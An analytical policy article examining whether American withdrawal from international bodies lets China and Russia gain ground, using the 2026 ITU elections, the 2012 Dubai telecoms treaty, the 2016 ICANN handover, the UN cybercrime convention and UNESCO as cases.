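Bogdan-Martin ran unopposed for a second term and won 164 of the 173 votes cast, according to Telecompaper's *ITU member states return Bogdan-Martin for second term unopposed*. The election for deputy went to a third round, as The Peninsula's *Bogdan-Martin re-elected ITU chief as deputy's election heads to third round* (2026) reported. An Estonian candidate defeated the sitting development director, Cosmas Zavazava of Zimbabwe.

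| Post | Elected in November 2026 | Country |
|---|---|---|
| Secretary-General | Doreen Bogdan-Martin | United States |
| Deputy Secretary-General | Adel Darwish | Bahrain |
| Director, Standardization | Seizo Onoe | Japan |
| Director, Radiocommunication | Eric Fournier | France |
| Director, Development | Nele Leosk | Estonia |

The United States and China each won seats on the Council and the Radio Regulations Board. No African holds any of the five top posts.

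Alexander (2026), in *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling*, reads the results as a victory for democracies and notes that Europe and the Trump administration are cooperating in the ITU despite their quarrels elsewhere. She also thinks open battles over internet governance are fading there, largely because the United States gave up its oversight of the domain name system in 2016. She has a stake in this explanation, because she was the chief career official managing the handover for the American government. The proposals submitted before Doha suggest that the disputes over internet governance are continuing.

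The result is more useful as a test of Hulvey's argument that every American exit gives China material for winning over developing countries. Ten months after Washington announced its departure from 66 organisations, the American candidate ran unopposed and 95 percent of those voting supported her, which suggests that any such effect is not quick.

This is only one election, and the incumbent was unusually strong. Alexander credits Bogdan-Martin with raising billions of dollars in commitments to connect more people and producing a budget surplus. Some governments may have voted for her because of her experience at the ITU, despite her nationality. An election for an open post, with a good Chinese candidate, would be a harder test.

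### American efforts to narrow the ITU's work

The United States has recently come closest to being absent from the ITU at the ITU's development conference in Baku, held from 17 to 28 November 2025. It sent a senior delegation. On the first day, Olivia Trusty, a member of the Federal Communications Commission (the American telecoms regulator), told the conference that "open, secure, reliable, and interoperable communications" were the foundation of shared prosperity (Trusty (2025), in *U.S. Policy Statement*). The delegation later announced it was leaving several of the ad hoc groups in which members negotiate wording.

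According to Alais, the Americans called for the ITU to go "back to basics" by limiting itself to telecommunications and digital development. They rejected references to the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for 2030, which they saw as infringing national sovereignty. They also opposed broad language on climate change, diversity and gender unless it related directly to the ITU's technical work. They said they supported equality and non-discrimination, but warned that a wider mandate would weaken an agency that was already short of money.

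After the Americans left some of the smaller groups, the conference still amended 44 resolutions, adopted four new ones, and agreed on an action plan and a declaration (ITU, 2026). These totals don't show whether the texts moved toward Chinese preferences. A researcher could find out by comparing the resolutions from the groups the Americans left with those from the groups where they stayed. This would be a better comparison than most in this field because both sets come from the same two weeks and the same delegations. But the Americans presumably left the groups where they expected to lose, so the two sets would have differed somewhat even if the Americans had stayed in all of them.

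Outside Baku, the United States has pursued the same aim by taking part. In a submission, it asked the experts preparing an ITU policy forum to cover only proven solutions to environmental threats within the agency's telecoms work, such as early warning systems for disasters.

In 2022, the ITU's plenipotentiary conference adopted Resolution 214, which sets out the ITU's role in AI and grew out of proposals from the United States, Canada and European governments. Four years later, the Trump administration wanted to rewrite it. Anthony Rutkowski, a telecoms consultant who opposed the changes, described them in CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU "Artificial Intelligence" Resolution*. The American text would have replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", removed references to shared concerns, and prohibited ITU work in support of AI governance, regulation and ethics. Five other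 proposals, including a joint one from China, India and Vietnam, were more modest.

The ITU's published priorities from Doha give the Americans part of what they wanted. *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the members agreed to promote secure AI systems that work together, to support international AI standards and good practice for communications networks, and to help developing countries build the skills to benefit from AI. The list doesn't mention AI ethics or regulation. But a short public summary could easily leave out a politically awkward paragraph, so the omission doesn't show that the members accepted the American ban.

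The American delegation did not get as narrow an agenda as it had asked for. The members also agreed to address the effect of telecoms on climate change, including through energy efficiency and reuse of materials, and to continue work on sustainable cities. These commitments stay close to the ITU's technical subjects, so the delegation may have accepted them as a compromise.

The other large question in Doha was how much authority the ITU should have over the internet. In August, the Internet Society's *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026) asked whether the conference would respect the UN General Assembly's recent support for multistakeholder governance, or use its resolutions to expand the ITU's role in internet governance and standards. The Council of the EU's *EU Lines to Take in view of the ITU Plenipotentiary Conference 2026* (2026), dated June, had already committed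 member states to defending the multistakeholder model. Proposals for a larger ITU role would therefore have met resistance in Doha even if the American delegation had not attended.

Representatives of 179 countries attended, and 158 signed the conference's Final Acts. The ITU didn't explain in its closing announcement what happened to the internet proposals, and only authorised ITU users can open the provisional text. It is therefore not yet publicly clear how members dealt with the most contentious proposal, a call to reopen negotiations on the telecoms treaty that had divided them in 2012.

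## Internet governance: the refused treaty of 2012 and the domain-name handover of 2016

The United States made two decisions about the internet that looked like withdrawals, although it left no international body. In December 2012 it refused to sign a revised telecoms treaty at an ITU conference in Dubai. At the end of September 2016 it allowed its contract with ICANN, which coordinates domain names, to expire.

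A government that refuses a treaty avoids new obligations and keeps its vote in the body that wrote it. One that gives up a privilege loses a power other members never had, but keeps the rights they all share. Neither loses its seat, as a government that leaves the body does. Critics of both American decisions nevertheless made predictions very close to the vacuum hypothesis, and enough time has passed to check them.

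### Who runs names, numbers and protocols

Every device on the internet needs a numerical address, and the domain name system translates memorable names into those addresses. ICANN, a non-profit company in California, coordinates the top level of that system. It also hands out blocks of addresses to five regional registries, which pass them on to network operators.

The IETF writes the protocols. Anyone can join its mailing lists and propose or criticise a text. People take part as individuals, and working groups look for rough consensus instead of voting. The Internet Society, which helps fund the IETF, stresses that the finished protocols are free for anyone to use and that adopting them is voluntary.

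Governments advise ICANN through a committee but have no vote on its board. Russia, China and a number of developing countries have long wanted governments to make ICANN's decisions together, preferably within the UN. They argued for this at a UN summit held in two parts, in 2003 and 2005. APC's *The World Summit on the Information Society* describes intense arguments over internet governance at both parts. The summit ended in a compromise that included a commitment to involve companies, engineers and civil society, and created the Internet Governance Forum, which discusses policy but makes no rules.

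The compromise left the American contract with ICANN in place, so supporters of UN control could point out that one government already had a special role and ask why other governments should not have an equal one.

### The Dubai conference

The International Telecommunication Regulations are a treaty that sets general principles for international telecoms traffic and how operators pay each other for it. Governments had last revised them in Melbourne in 1988, when state monopolies still ran most telephone networks. The Dubai conference was supposed to update them. An account of the talks by Pepper and Sharp, two Cisco employees, lists mobile roaming, fraud, numbering, naming, addressing and the internet among the topics that delegates debated.

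The most ambitious proposal failed early. Russia, China, Saudi Arabia and several other countries prepared a text giving governments equal rights to manage the internet, including its names and addresses. They withdrew it within days, after somebody leaked it and Western delegations objected. The dispute then narrowed to four shorter passages:

- An article on security committed governments to try to keep international networks secure and robust.
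- An article on spam asked them to try to limit unsolicited bulk messages. American officials argued that a government has to examine messages to recognise spam, so the article could serve as an excuse for censorship.
- A sentence in the preamble recognised "the right of access of Member States to international telecommunication services". Countries under American sanctions had complained of losing access to online services.
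- A separate resolution, not part of the treaty, stated that all governments should have an equal role in international internet governance, and invited them to discuss internet policy at the ITU.

The treaty's final text does not mention the internet and excludes the content of communications. According to Digital Watch's *International telecommunication regulations (WCIT-12)*, critics were not reassured because they found it difficult to read some provisions as applying only to traditional telecoms, and because the treaty's definition of telecommunication, unchanged since 1988, covers signals of any nature sent by wire or radio. The resolution is a little easier to defend, because its phrase about an equal role for governments came from the 2005 summit, where the United States accepted it.

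Before the conference, the ITU's Secretary-General, Hamadoun Touré, had promised to proceed by consensus. But on the night of 12 December the chair asked delegates to raise their nameplates to gauge their support, and then treated the internet resolution as adopted. The chair denied that this had been a vote, so there is no official count. The next day Iran called for a formal vote on the sentence about access, which passed by 77 votes to 33, with eight abstentions. According to Intellectual Property Watch's *WCIT split after split vote on internet governance resolution* (2012), that vote ended both the debate and any chance of a treaty that most members would accept.

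The American ambassador, Terry Kramer, said the United States "cannot sign" the regulations "in their current form", according to eWeek's *WCIT Treaty Talks End in Dubai With Walkout of U.S., Allies*. ITU's *Conference concludes in Dubai* counted 151 countries at the conference. Of the 144 with the right to vote, 89 signed and 55 did not.

The countries that refused to sign included every European Union member, Japan and Australia, but also Kenya, Costa Rica and Colombia. Asia was divided. Fierce Wireless' *Fear and loathing at the WCIT* lists China, Indonesia, Singapore and Vietnam among the signatories, while India did not sign.

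American delegates took part in the talks and still lost the vote on the sentence. With 77 countries in favour, they would have lost even if all 55 countries that later declined to sign had voted against it. But before the vote, they and their allies had probably helped to defeat the Russian proposal, exclude content from the treaty and keep the internet resolution outside it. They lost none of that influence by refusing to sign afterwards.

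### What refusal changed

The 2012 treaty took effect in 2015, but only for countries that had accepted it. The 1988 version still binds the others. Under the general law of treaties, it also applies between a country that has accepted both versions and one that has accepted only the 1988 version. Telecoms relations between China and the United States therefore remained under the 1988 rules, even though China had signed the new ones.

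The new treaty changed little even for countries that accepted it. Most of its disputed articles only ask governments to "endeavour" to do something. China had already been filtering its internet for more than a decade without such a treaty when DW's *New telecom rules worry US* (2012) reported the American fear that the rules would encourage internet censorship.

Governments have since tried to find out whether anyone uses either version. ITU's *Final Report of the Expert Group on ITRs* (2026) describes two surveys with different results. European governments asked operators in their region and found no examples of use, and no sign that having two treaties caused the industry any trouble. A group of former Soviet states, including Russia, found that its operators do apply the regulations, in some cases by citing them in commercial contracts. Each result suited the position of the side that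 ran the survey, but the two don't necessarily conflict, since operators in the two regions may write their contracts differently.

The fourth link in the vacuum argument, from the rules to what people outside the body do, was therefore weak here. It was probably weaker still because 55 countries refused the treaty. If the United States had refused alone, it would have had the same legal protection, but the treaty would have covered Europe, Japan and India. Supporters of ITU authority could then have called it the world's agreed rules.

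### Fourteen years of review

The ITU has spent much of the time since the 2012 Dubai conference trying to decide what to do with the two treaties. Its Council set up an expert group in 2016 and reconvened it in 2019 and 2023. The group held 16 meetings in all, and in March 2026 it reported that its members still did not agree on how to proceed.

The United States took part throughout the last round. An American official was one of the group's six vice-chairs, and the government submitted papers to four of its six meetings, including one for the meeting of 19 January 2026, twelve days after Trump ordered withdrawals from 66 other organisations. China submitted a paper on new trends that might affect the treaty.

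Some members wanted a revised treaty to cover artificial intelligence, cybersecurity, satellite constellations, spam, data protection and online trade. Richard Hill, a former ITU official who wrote more of the group's papers than any government did, suggested barring AI systems from full autonomous control of critical systems in the international network. Others replied that a treaty is too inflexible for subjects that change so quickly.

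According to the report, governments could stop the discussions, pause them until there is consensus, convene another expert group, or hold a new treaty conference. The Regional Commonwealth in the Field of Communications (RCC), the group of former Soviet states, wants a new treaty conference and put it on a list of priorities for the ITU's 2026 conference in Doha (RCC, 2026).

In a statement attached to the expert group's report, the RCC complains that some countries make technology agreements among themselves outside the ITU and then lose interest in the ITU's own treaty, which it says has already led to a decline in discussion. By the RCC's account, Western indifference has held Russia back, whereas the vacuum hypothesis would predict that it helps Russia. This case only partly tests the effect of absence, because the indifferent countries kept attending and objecting.

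CircleID reported that proposals to reopen the treaty and proposals to end the reviews both reached Doha, but the ITU's closing announcement did not give the outcome. The result matters less than it might seem, because a new conference could not impose a new treaty on the countries that refused the last one. The Internet Society opposed reopening the talks because doing so would still take up governments' time and could revive discussion of treaty rules for the internet.

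### What the United States gave up in 2016

The American contract with ICANN covered a few clerical tasks with large consequences. The most sensitive was maintaining the root zone, the master list that computers use to find the records for each top-level domain, such as .com or .cn. If the managers of .cn wanted to change an entry, they asked ICANN, which checked the request. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, then authorised the change, and Verisign, an American company, made it. The contract also covered allocating address blocks to the regional registries and maintaining lists of the technical values used in the IETF's protocols.

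The government paid ICANN nothing for this work. The government's influence came from its power to give the contract to someone else. It briefly appeared ready to do so in March 2012, when it rejected ICANN's bid to renew, but it accepted a later bid. In theory, the NTIA could also have refused to authorise a change for political reasons, though it isn't known to have done so. The contract gave the government no control over what anyone published online.

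In March 2014, nine months after Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance, the NTIA announced that it intended to give up this role. One of its conditions was that the replacement could not be run by governments or an intergovernmental organisation.

Opponents predicted that this condition would not hold. In September 2016 Senator Ted Cruz told the Senate that the Obama administration was about to give control of the internet to "an international body akin to the United Nations". At a hearing a few days later, he asked people to imagine an internet run like China or Russia. Donald Trump's presidential campaign warned that "Internet freedom will be lost for good".

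L. Gordon Crovitz, a Wall Street Journal columnist, gave the most specific reason to expect a UN takeover. He argued that without an American government contract, ICANN would lose its protection from antitrust law and would have to place itself under another government body, most likely the UN. Four states sued to stop the handover, but a federal judge in Texas refused to block it, and the contract expired at the end of September.

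### The safeguards

ICANN rewrote its bylaws before the handover. A group representing domain registries, address registries, internet users and governments can now reject ICANN's budget, block changes to its basic rules or remove its directors. People harmed by a decision can take it to an independent panel whose rulings bind ICANN. The bylaws also bar ICANN from regulating online content.

Other rules specifically limit governments. ICANN's board has to give special weight to advice from the governments' advisory committee only when no government objects to it, and even then the board can reject the advice by a 60 percent vote. If the board follows the governments' advice and others challenge the decision, the governments cannot vote on the challenge.

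A single objection is therefore enough to deprive a Chinese or Russian proposal of its special weight. The United States still has its seat on the committee and can object, as can a smaller member such as Estonia. The handover removed a power that only the United States had, and the new bylaws made it harder for any government, including the American one, to gain a similar one.

### Ten years of record

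None of the predicted takeovers has happened. ICANN is still a private company in California, and no UN body supervises it. It has not needed the protection that Crovitz expected it to seek. In 2018 the first Trump administration asked the public whether it should try to undo the handover, then left it in place.

The clearest test of whether governments control ICANN came in 2022. Days after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine asked ICANN to revoke Russia's top-level domains and help shut down root servers in Russia. ICANN refused, saying it had no authority or mandate to punish anyone by cutting off access. An organisation that gave in easily to governments might have agreed, since most wealthy democracies supported Ukraine. Brazil, Peru and other Amazon countries also lost a long dispute with ICANN over the domain .amazon. They wanted a say in how it was used, but ICANN gave it to the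 American retailer without their agreement.

American authorities have kept some influence too. In 2020 ICANN blocked the sale of the company that runs .org to a private investment firm after California's attorney general objected. The Commerce Department's agreement with Verisign still limits what the company can charge for .com names. So the 2016 handover partly shifted American influence from one form to others.

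A company caused a serious crisis in the naming and numbering system this decade. Its commercial dispute over a large block of addresses led to years of litigation against Africa's regional registry and left the registry without a working board. Nobody in the Senate debate seems to have predicted this, and keeping the American contract would probably not have prevented it.

Freedom House, an American organisation that scores countries on internet freedom, recorded a global decline in every annual report from 2016 to 2025. But governments restricted the internet through national laws, filtering and shutdowns, none of which require ICANN's help. Nanni (2022) similarly concludes in *Rising China and Internet Governance* that China's government tightened control through domestic regulation and technology instead of building a separate internet, because Chinese companies and other organisations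 wanted the benefits of a global network.

Nanni's doctoral thesis is also the best evidence on whether Chinese participants changed the internet bodies from inside. It draws on documents, 29 interviews, and mailing lists at ICANN, the IETF and 3GPP. Nanni found that Chinese participants increasingly adapted to multistakeholder governance as they became more influential in it, and that the Chinese government does not fully control the country's private companies. The second finding is harder to establish from outside, and engineers who work in these bodies have some reason to tell an interviewer that those bodies work well. Still, if the handover had made Chinese control possible, some of it should have been visible by 2022.

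The record counts strongly against the predictions of a rapid takeover. It can't show that the handover itself did no harm, because the contract may have protected very little. If so, the decade would have gone much the same with or without the contract.

### Did giving up control weaken the case for the UN?

Supporters of the handover make the stronger claim that it helped the American side. Fiona Alexander, who managed the handover for the American government, writes that it "defanged" charges that Washington controlled the internet. Her claim needs evidence from people with less at stake in the handover.

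The behaviour of undecided governments offers some support. India had proposed a UN committee for internet policy in 2011 and declined to sign in Dubai, but in 2015, after the NTIA had announced its plan, it declared support for the multistakeholder model. Brazil, whose president had denounced American surveillance at the UN in 2013, hosted a conference in April 2014 that also endorsed the model. The special American role had put off countries like these. But the handover was one of several reasons for the shift. Brazil had been working with ICANN before the announcement, and India had elected a new government in 2014 that was eager to attract technology companies.

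The UN General Assembly reaffirmed the multistakeholder model in its 2025 review of the World Summit on the Information Society and made the Internet Governance Forum permanent. CADE's *UN member states adopt WSIS+20 outcome document* reports that some member states wanted a separate segment of the Forum for governments, that others feared this would make the Forum less open to everyone else, and that they settled on compromise wording.

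The evidence gives less support to Alexander's view that open battles over internet governance are fading. At the ITU's standards assembly in 2024, according to the DNS Research Federation, some members proposed vague language that seemed to call for government involvement in how the regional registries manage addresses. Another proposal would have deleted a resolution on countries' own top-level domains. Both failed to gain consensus, but only after intense negotiations. Convergencia Latina's *United States to fight ITU move to become internet regulator* (2026) reported that in February 2026 the NTIA, which had given up the contract, promised to fight any attempt by the ITU to become an internet regulator.

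So the handover probably deprived supporters of UN control of an argument and perhaps some allies, but it didn't change what Russia and its partners wanted. A better test would compare how many governments backed proposals for UN control before and after 2016. Those governments would be hard to count, because the ITU settles most such proposals by negotiation, without a recorded vote.

### When China stayed away

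One major power did stay away from an internet body for a time. In 2001 the Chinese government stopped attending ICANN's governmental committee because Taiwan took part in it. It returned in 2009, after the committee began listing Taiwan as Chinese Taipei.

China lost little by staying away. Its engineers and companies continued to work with ICANN, and a Chinese computer scientist, Hualin Qian, sat on the board from 2003 to 2006. The government argued its case at the UN summit instead. It won a concession over Taiwan's name in return for coming back, and the following year ICANN approved top-level domains in Chinese characters, which China had long wanted. The United States gained nothing obvious from China's absence, but it had little left to gain because it already held the contract and the committee could only give advice. Still, the episode fits the expectation that in a multistakeholder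 body, an absent government loses less than one whose companies and engineers stay away.

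## The UN cybercrime convention: a Russian initiative negotiated with the United States present

Russia failed to write government control of the internet into the 2012 telecoms treaty, but it had more success with a treaty on cybercrime. In 2019 it won a UN General Assembly vote to start negotiations, which the United States opposed. American diplomats still took part in the talks until governments agreed a text in 2024. Because the United States stayed in the negotiations, the convention serves as a control case, like the ITU.

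### The Budapest Convention and Russia's objection to it

Police in Portugal investigating a fraud may need records from a server in Canada, and they need a legal way to ask for them. The Council of Europe, an organisation of European states concerned mainly with human rights, opened the Budapest Convention for signature in 2001 to provide one. The treaty requires its parties to outlaw hacking, computer fraud and similar acts, give their police powers to collect electronic evidence, and help with one another's investigations. The United States, Canada, Japan and South Africa joined the negotiations. By June 2026 the treaty had 82 parties, according to the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026).

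Other countries can join only after a review of their laws and with the consent of every existing party. Propp and Kennedy-Mayo (2025), in *From Budapest to Hanoi*, write that this maintains legal standards, but that some developing countries see the treaty as European and unrepresentative. China, India and Russia have stayed out.

Russia belonged to the Council of Europe at the time and helped prepare the Budapest Convention, but never signed it. From 2004 its foreign ministry campaigned against Article 32, which lets investigators obtain data stored in another member country without asking its government, if the data are public or the person entitled to disclose them agrees. Russia called this a threat to its sovereignty. Alexander Seger, a former executive secretary of the convention's committee, points out in Just Security that ministers had already agreed the provision at a G8 meeting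 in Moscow in 1999. He thinks Russia really wanted a treaty that would help governments control the information their citizens see.

Seger helped to run the treaty that Russia hoped to replace, so he isn't neutral. But the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Press release on the UN General Assembly vote* (2019) gives his account some support. In it, the ministry welcomed the resolution that started the talks as a boost to "states' digital sovereignty over their information space".

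### How Russia won the forum

Russia lobbied for a UN cybercrime treaty in 2010 but got only a group of experts, who met seven times without agreeing that a treaty was needed. In October 2017 it sent a complete draft to all UN members. Two years later, Russia and 46 other countries sponsored a resolution to open negotiations.

The General Assembly adopted the resolution, *Countering the use of information and communications technologies for criminal purposes* (2019), on 27 December 2019 by 79 votes to 60, with 33 abstentions. The United States, Japan and every EU member voted against it. India, South Africa, Kenya and Singapore voted with Russia and China, while Brazil and Mexico abstained. The presence of the United States did not prevent the resolution from passing.

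The United States did better in May 2021, when the General Assembly set the rules for the talks. Russia proposed that the negotiating committee should seek consensus and otherwise follow the Assembly's normal procedures, which would have let a simple majority settle many disputes. Brazil proposed an amendment requiring a two-thirds majority on substantive matters. The United States and the EU supported it, and it passed by 88 votes to 42, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Resolution Outlining Terms for Negotiating Cybercrime Treaty*. A British amendment, which passed by 82 votes to 33, removed each government's power to exclude particular non-governmental groups from the talks. China opposed both amendments.

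The two-thirds rule gave the states that had voted against the 2019 resolution a way to block Russian proposals. Their 60 votes had been 43 percent of those cast for or against it, too few to defeat it under majority rule but more than the third they now needed. Without the American vote, their share would still have been about 43 percent.

### The negotiations, 2022–2024

The first session opened in New York four days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Russia and its partners had elected an Algerian ambassador, Faouzia Boumaiza Mebarki, as chair over American and European opposition. Propp and Kennedy-Mayo think she was fair. American allies held some of the posts below hers. In the last session, an Australian vice-chair guided work on investigative powers and international cooperation, and a Japanese vice-chair handled prevention and technical assistance.

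That session ended in August 2024 with an attempt to remove parts of the text. Mebarki proposed adopting it by consensus, Iran objected, and the committee held seven votes on deletions that Iran wanted. Russia voted with Iran every time and lost every time. The United Nations' *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee to Elaborate a Comprehensive International Convention* (2024) gives the counts. Three of the votes concerned general human rights safeguards:

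| Passage Iran wanted to delete | To delete | To keep | Abstained | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in the treaty permits the suppression of human rights | 23 | 102 | 26 | Abstained |
| Limits on investigators' powers, such as independent review | 11 | 110 | 30 | No recorded vote |
| A right to refuse help with political persecution | 25 | 109 | 17 | To delete |

The other four votes were on Iranian proposals to remove qualifications and options from the offences involving sexual images. One proposal received 51 votes in favour and 94 against.

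Russia kept little of its 2019 majority in the 2024 votes. Of the 79 countries that had voted to start the talks, 21 voted to delete the first passage in the table, while 19, including South Africa, Thailand and Algeria (the chair's country), voted to keep it. Many of the rest abstained. Quite a few governments evidently wanted a UN cybercrime treaty but not Russia's version of it.

After the seven votes, the committee approved the whole text without a vote. The General Assembly adopted it, also without a vote, on 24 December 2024.

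### Russia's draft and the final text

Russia's 2017 *Draft United Nations Convention on Cooperation in Combating Information Crimes* covered hacking and malicious software, but also spam, copyright infringement and the online publication of another country's state secrets. Under the state secrets provision, a Brazilian newspaper that put Russian secrets marked as such online could have committed a crime in Brazil. In August 2023 Russia's delegation also insisted on provisions against extremism, Nazism and terrorism, according to TASS's *Russia insists UN document on IT technologies include anti-terrorist, anti-Nazi provisions*.

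The final convention requires countries to outlaw 11 kinds of conduct. Eight, including hacking, computer fraud and child sexual abuse material, closely follow the Budapest Convention. The other three are the grooming of children, the sharing of intimate images without consent, and money laundering. Spam, state secrets and extremism are not on the list. The convention does require countries to treat crimes under other UN treaties they have joined, such as drug trafficking, as crimes when committed online. This requirement resembles an article in the Russian draft but creates no new offences.

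The comparison on human rights is less one-sided. The opening chapter of Russia's draft had an article on sovereignty but none on human rights, whereas the final text has both. But the draft also required national laws to give "adequate protection of human rights and liberties" when police used their new powers, and it cited the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main UN human rights treaty in this area. Russia had copied this passage almost word for word from the Budapest Convention. The final text refers only to each country's obligations under human rights law and doesn't mention the Covenant, possibly in part because China has never ratified it.

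On electronic evidence, both texts borrow the Budapest Convention's main investigative powers, such as ordering a company to preserve data. Russia's draft extended these powers to "other unlawful acts" as well as crimes, while the final text limits them to crimes. The final text is still broad, because one government can ask another for electronic evidence of any "serious crime", meaning one with a maximum sentence of at least four years. For example, insulting the president would qualify in a country that punishes it with five years in prison. Under the third passage in the table, the government receiving the request can refuse if it believes the purpose is to punish someone for their political opinions.

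Russia also avoided the provision it had most disliked in the Budapest Convention, Article 32, which has no counterpart in the UN text. The UN text also lacks the newer tools that Budapest members agreed in 2022 for getting data across borders faster. American and European police therefore still have reasons to prefer the older treaty.

### Who won, and what the American seat was worth

FDD's *The UN Cybercrime Treaty* (2025), from a hawkish Washington think tank, describes the convention as a platform for authoritarian ideas about state control of the internet. Russia did get much of what the paper says it got. It moved cybercrime from a treaty with selective membership to a body where every government has a vote, and obtained a convention that reaches well beyond hacking. The Atlantic Council's *The UN finally advances a convention on cybercrime* stresses that Russia also secured a promise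 of further talks on additional crimes.

Seger thinks Russia's opponents got most of what they wanted in the text. He attributes this to a coalition of democracies, most of them aligned with the Budapest Convention, that insisted on a narrow list of crimes and on safeguards. The Russian delegation's complaints are better evidence for this than Seger's opinion. In the final session, Russia (2024) objected that the draft still left out crimes that Russia had proposed throughout the talks. According to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’*, Moscow now plans to ratify the convention with reservations because it disagrees with parts of it.

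The Budapest Convention also grew while Russia was trying to replace it. It had about 65 parties in 2021 and has gained 17 since. The UN talks probably helped by drawing attention to the older treaty and giving Western governments a reason to recruit new members.

This evidence does not show what the United States contributed on its own. Its vote did not decide any of the counts. Even if all 60 countries that opposed the talks in 2019 had stayed away in 2024, at least 42 others would have voted to keep the first passage in the table, against 23 to delete it. But the passage was already in the draft by then. Propp and Kennedy-Mayo write that Western governments had sought these safeguards, and if none of those governments had taken part in the drafting, the text might have contained far fewer of them. So there is fairly good evidence that the coalition as a whole improved the text by taking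 part, but only weak evidence that any one member did. For the vacuum hypothesis, the case shows that a rival can set the agenda despite a full American effort to prevent it, and that its opponents can then keep much of what it wants out of the text.

### Objections from rights groups and companies

Rights groups and technology companies opposed the convention even after these changes. They mainly object that it makes police powers compulsory but leaves the safeguards largely to national law. The UN's human rights office said the article on safeguards lists possible protections but lets governments decide when and how to apply them. Supporters reply that the convention goes further than earlier UN crime treaties, none of which had a clause against using them to suppress rights.

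The critics also want the UN convention's powers to apply only to the 11 offences it lists. Propp and Kennedy-Mayo respond that the Budapest Convention's powers are just as broad. That is correct, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because any government can join the UN convention without a review of its laws.

Security researchers, who break into systems to find flaws before criminals do, worry that the ban on unauthorised access could cover them. They asked for an exemption, but the convention only mentions their work approvingly in an article on prevention. Its article on hacking tools does protect authorised testing. Companies also object to secrecy. A former industry delegate to the talks told Lawfare that the convention amounts to "a secret data access system". Propp and Kennedy-Mayo reply that investigations are normally confidential before trial, though critics worry about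 secrecy that never ends.

Governments can abuse national cybercrime laws without a UN treaty. Truthout cites the Philippines, where a court convicted the journalist Maria Ressa of "cyber libel" in 2020, and Tunisia, which has used its law against journalists and lawyers. Both countries are now parties to the Budapest Convention, so its stricter entry requirements do not guarantee that members won't abuse such laws. The UN convention adds a way for such governments to seek evidence from many more countries.

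The American government was divided. While its negotiators were accepting the text, it signed a Freedom Online Coalition statement warning that governments could use the treaty for repression at home and abroad. CEPA, a think tank in Washington, asked what the real American policy was. The United States left the coalition in January 2026.

### Signatures without ratifications

Seventy-two states signed the convention when it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *72 states sign first global UN Convention against Cybercrime*. They included Russia, China, Iran and North Korea, but also Britain, France and Australia, and the EU signed as an organisation. The United States did not sign, though Global Initiative reports that it hasn't ruled out doing so. Germany, Canada, India and Norway signed during 2026. Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime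 Convention Could Get Worse*, reports a total of 96 by early December.

Only Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam have ratified the convention, and the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* shows that Qatar opted out of the articles on child abuse material, grooming and intimate images. The convention takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification, so the fourth link in the vacuum argument, from the text to what governments do, is still untested.

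### The next round

Russia will try again in January 2027, when the committee meets to discuss a protocol, an additional treaty that could add crimes to the convention. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) describes the proposals. Russia wants to add extremism, public disorder and offences involving historical content, and a catch-all for other harmful acts online. China wants to outlaw the deliberate spread of false information with AI. It also wants payment and advertising companies to be liable if they should have known that criminals were using their services. The EU, Britain, Norway and New Zealand want governments to show that existing law leaves a gap before creating any new offence.

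The committee will work under the 2021 rules, so these proposals will need a two-thirds majority if consensus fails. The subject, the rules and most of the governments will be the same as in 2024. If the American delegation takes a much smaller part this time, comparing the two rounds would be one of the better available tests of how its absence affects the negotiations.

The committee will then send its results to a conference of the countries that have ratified the convention. Countries that have not ratified it will have no vote there, whereas the United States could refuse the ITU's 2012 treaty and still vote on later ITU decisions. If Russia's partners ratify quickly and Western governments do not, the coalition that kept extremism out of the convention in 2024 could be too small to keep it out of the protocol.

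## UNESCO: rules on AI ethics written without the United States

The United States had a seat and a vote in the cybercrime talks, but not in the 2021 UNESCO negotiations on the first worldwide text on the ethics of AI, because it had left the agency at the end of 2018. On paper, this case fits the vacuum hypothesis most closely, since a formal exit was followed by a text on a new technology. The Biden administration later cited Chinese rule-writing at UNESCO as a reason to rejoin. UNESCO has published an early draft, the adopted text and a report on the negotiations, so readers can check how much of the result appears to reflect Chinese influence.

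### Three exits and two returns

UNESCO runs the World Heritage list, supports education and science, and occasionally adopts non-binding recommendations. Its budget is about $1.4 billion. The reasons in the table come from von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, UN News (2025) and *Here We Go Again* (Cottiero and Haggard, 2025).

| Date | What the United States did | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| End of 1984 | Left | Complaints of mismanagement |
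| 2003 | Returned | UNESCO had cut its budget and changed its hiring; Washington wanted support for the Iraq war |
| 2011 | Stopped paying | UNESCO had admitted Palestine |
| End of 2018 | Left | Alleged anti-Israel bias, among other complaints |
| 2023 | Returned | Better management at UNESCO; rivalry with China |
| 31 December 2026 | Leaves | Palestine's membership; "divisive social and cultural causes" |

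The United States had stopped funding UNESCO and lost its vote there years before it left in 2018. American law forbids payments to any UN agency that admits Palestine as a full member, so the money stopped in 2011, under Barack Obama. After two years of missed dues, the United States lost its vote in the General Conference, the meeting of all members. By leaving in 2018, it mainly gave up the right to propose and oppose wording as a member. If American absence created a vacuum at UNESCO, much of it dates from 2011 to 2013.

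### China's money and posts

China became UNESCO's largest contributor around the time the United States left. China's funding was reportedly $65 million after Washington announced the exit in 2017 (Al-Monitor, 2025).

But a formula accounts for much of the increase. UNESCO divides its regular budget among members using the UN's scale of dues, which depends mostly on national income, adjusted for differences in membership. China's share on the UN scale rose from 7.9 percent in 2018 to 12 percent in 2019, even though the United States was still in the UN. At UNESCO, the other members also had to cover the United States' 22 percent, which raised China's share to about 15.4 percent (12 divided by 0.78). So about four points of the increase came from China's growing economy, and a little over three from the American exit.

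The US exit raised the shares of Japan, Germany and every other member in the same proportion, whatever their governments wanted. China overtook Japan, as it also did on the UN scale, but it did not have to overtake the United States, which had paid nothing since 2011.

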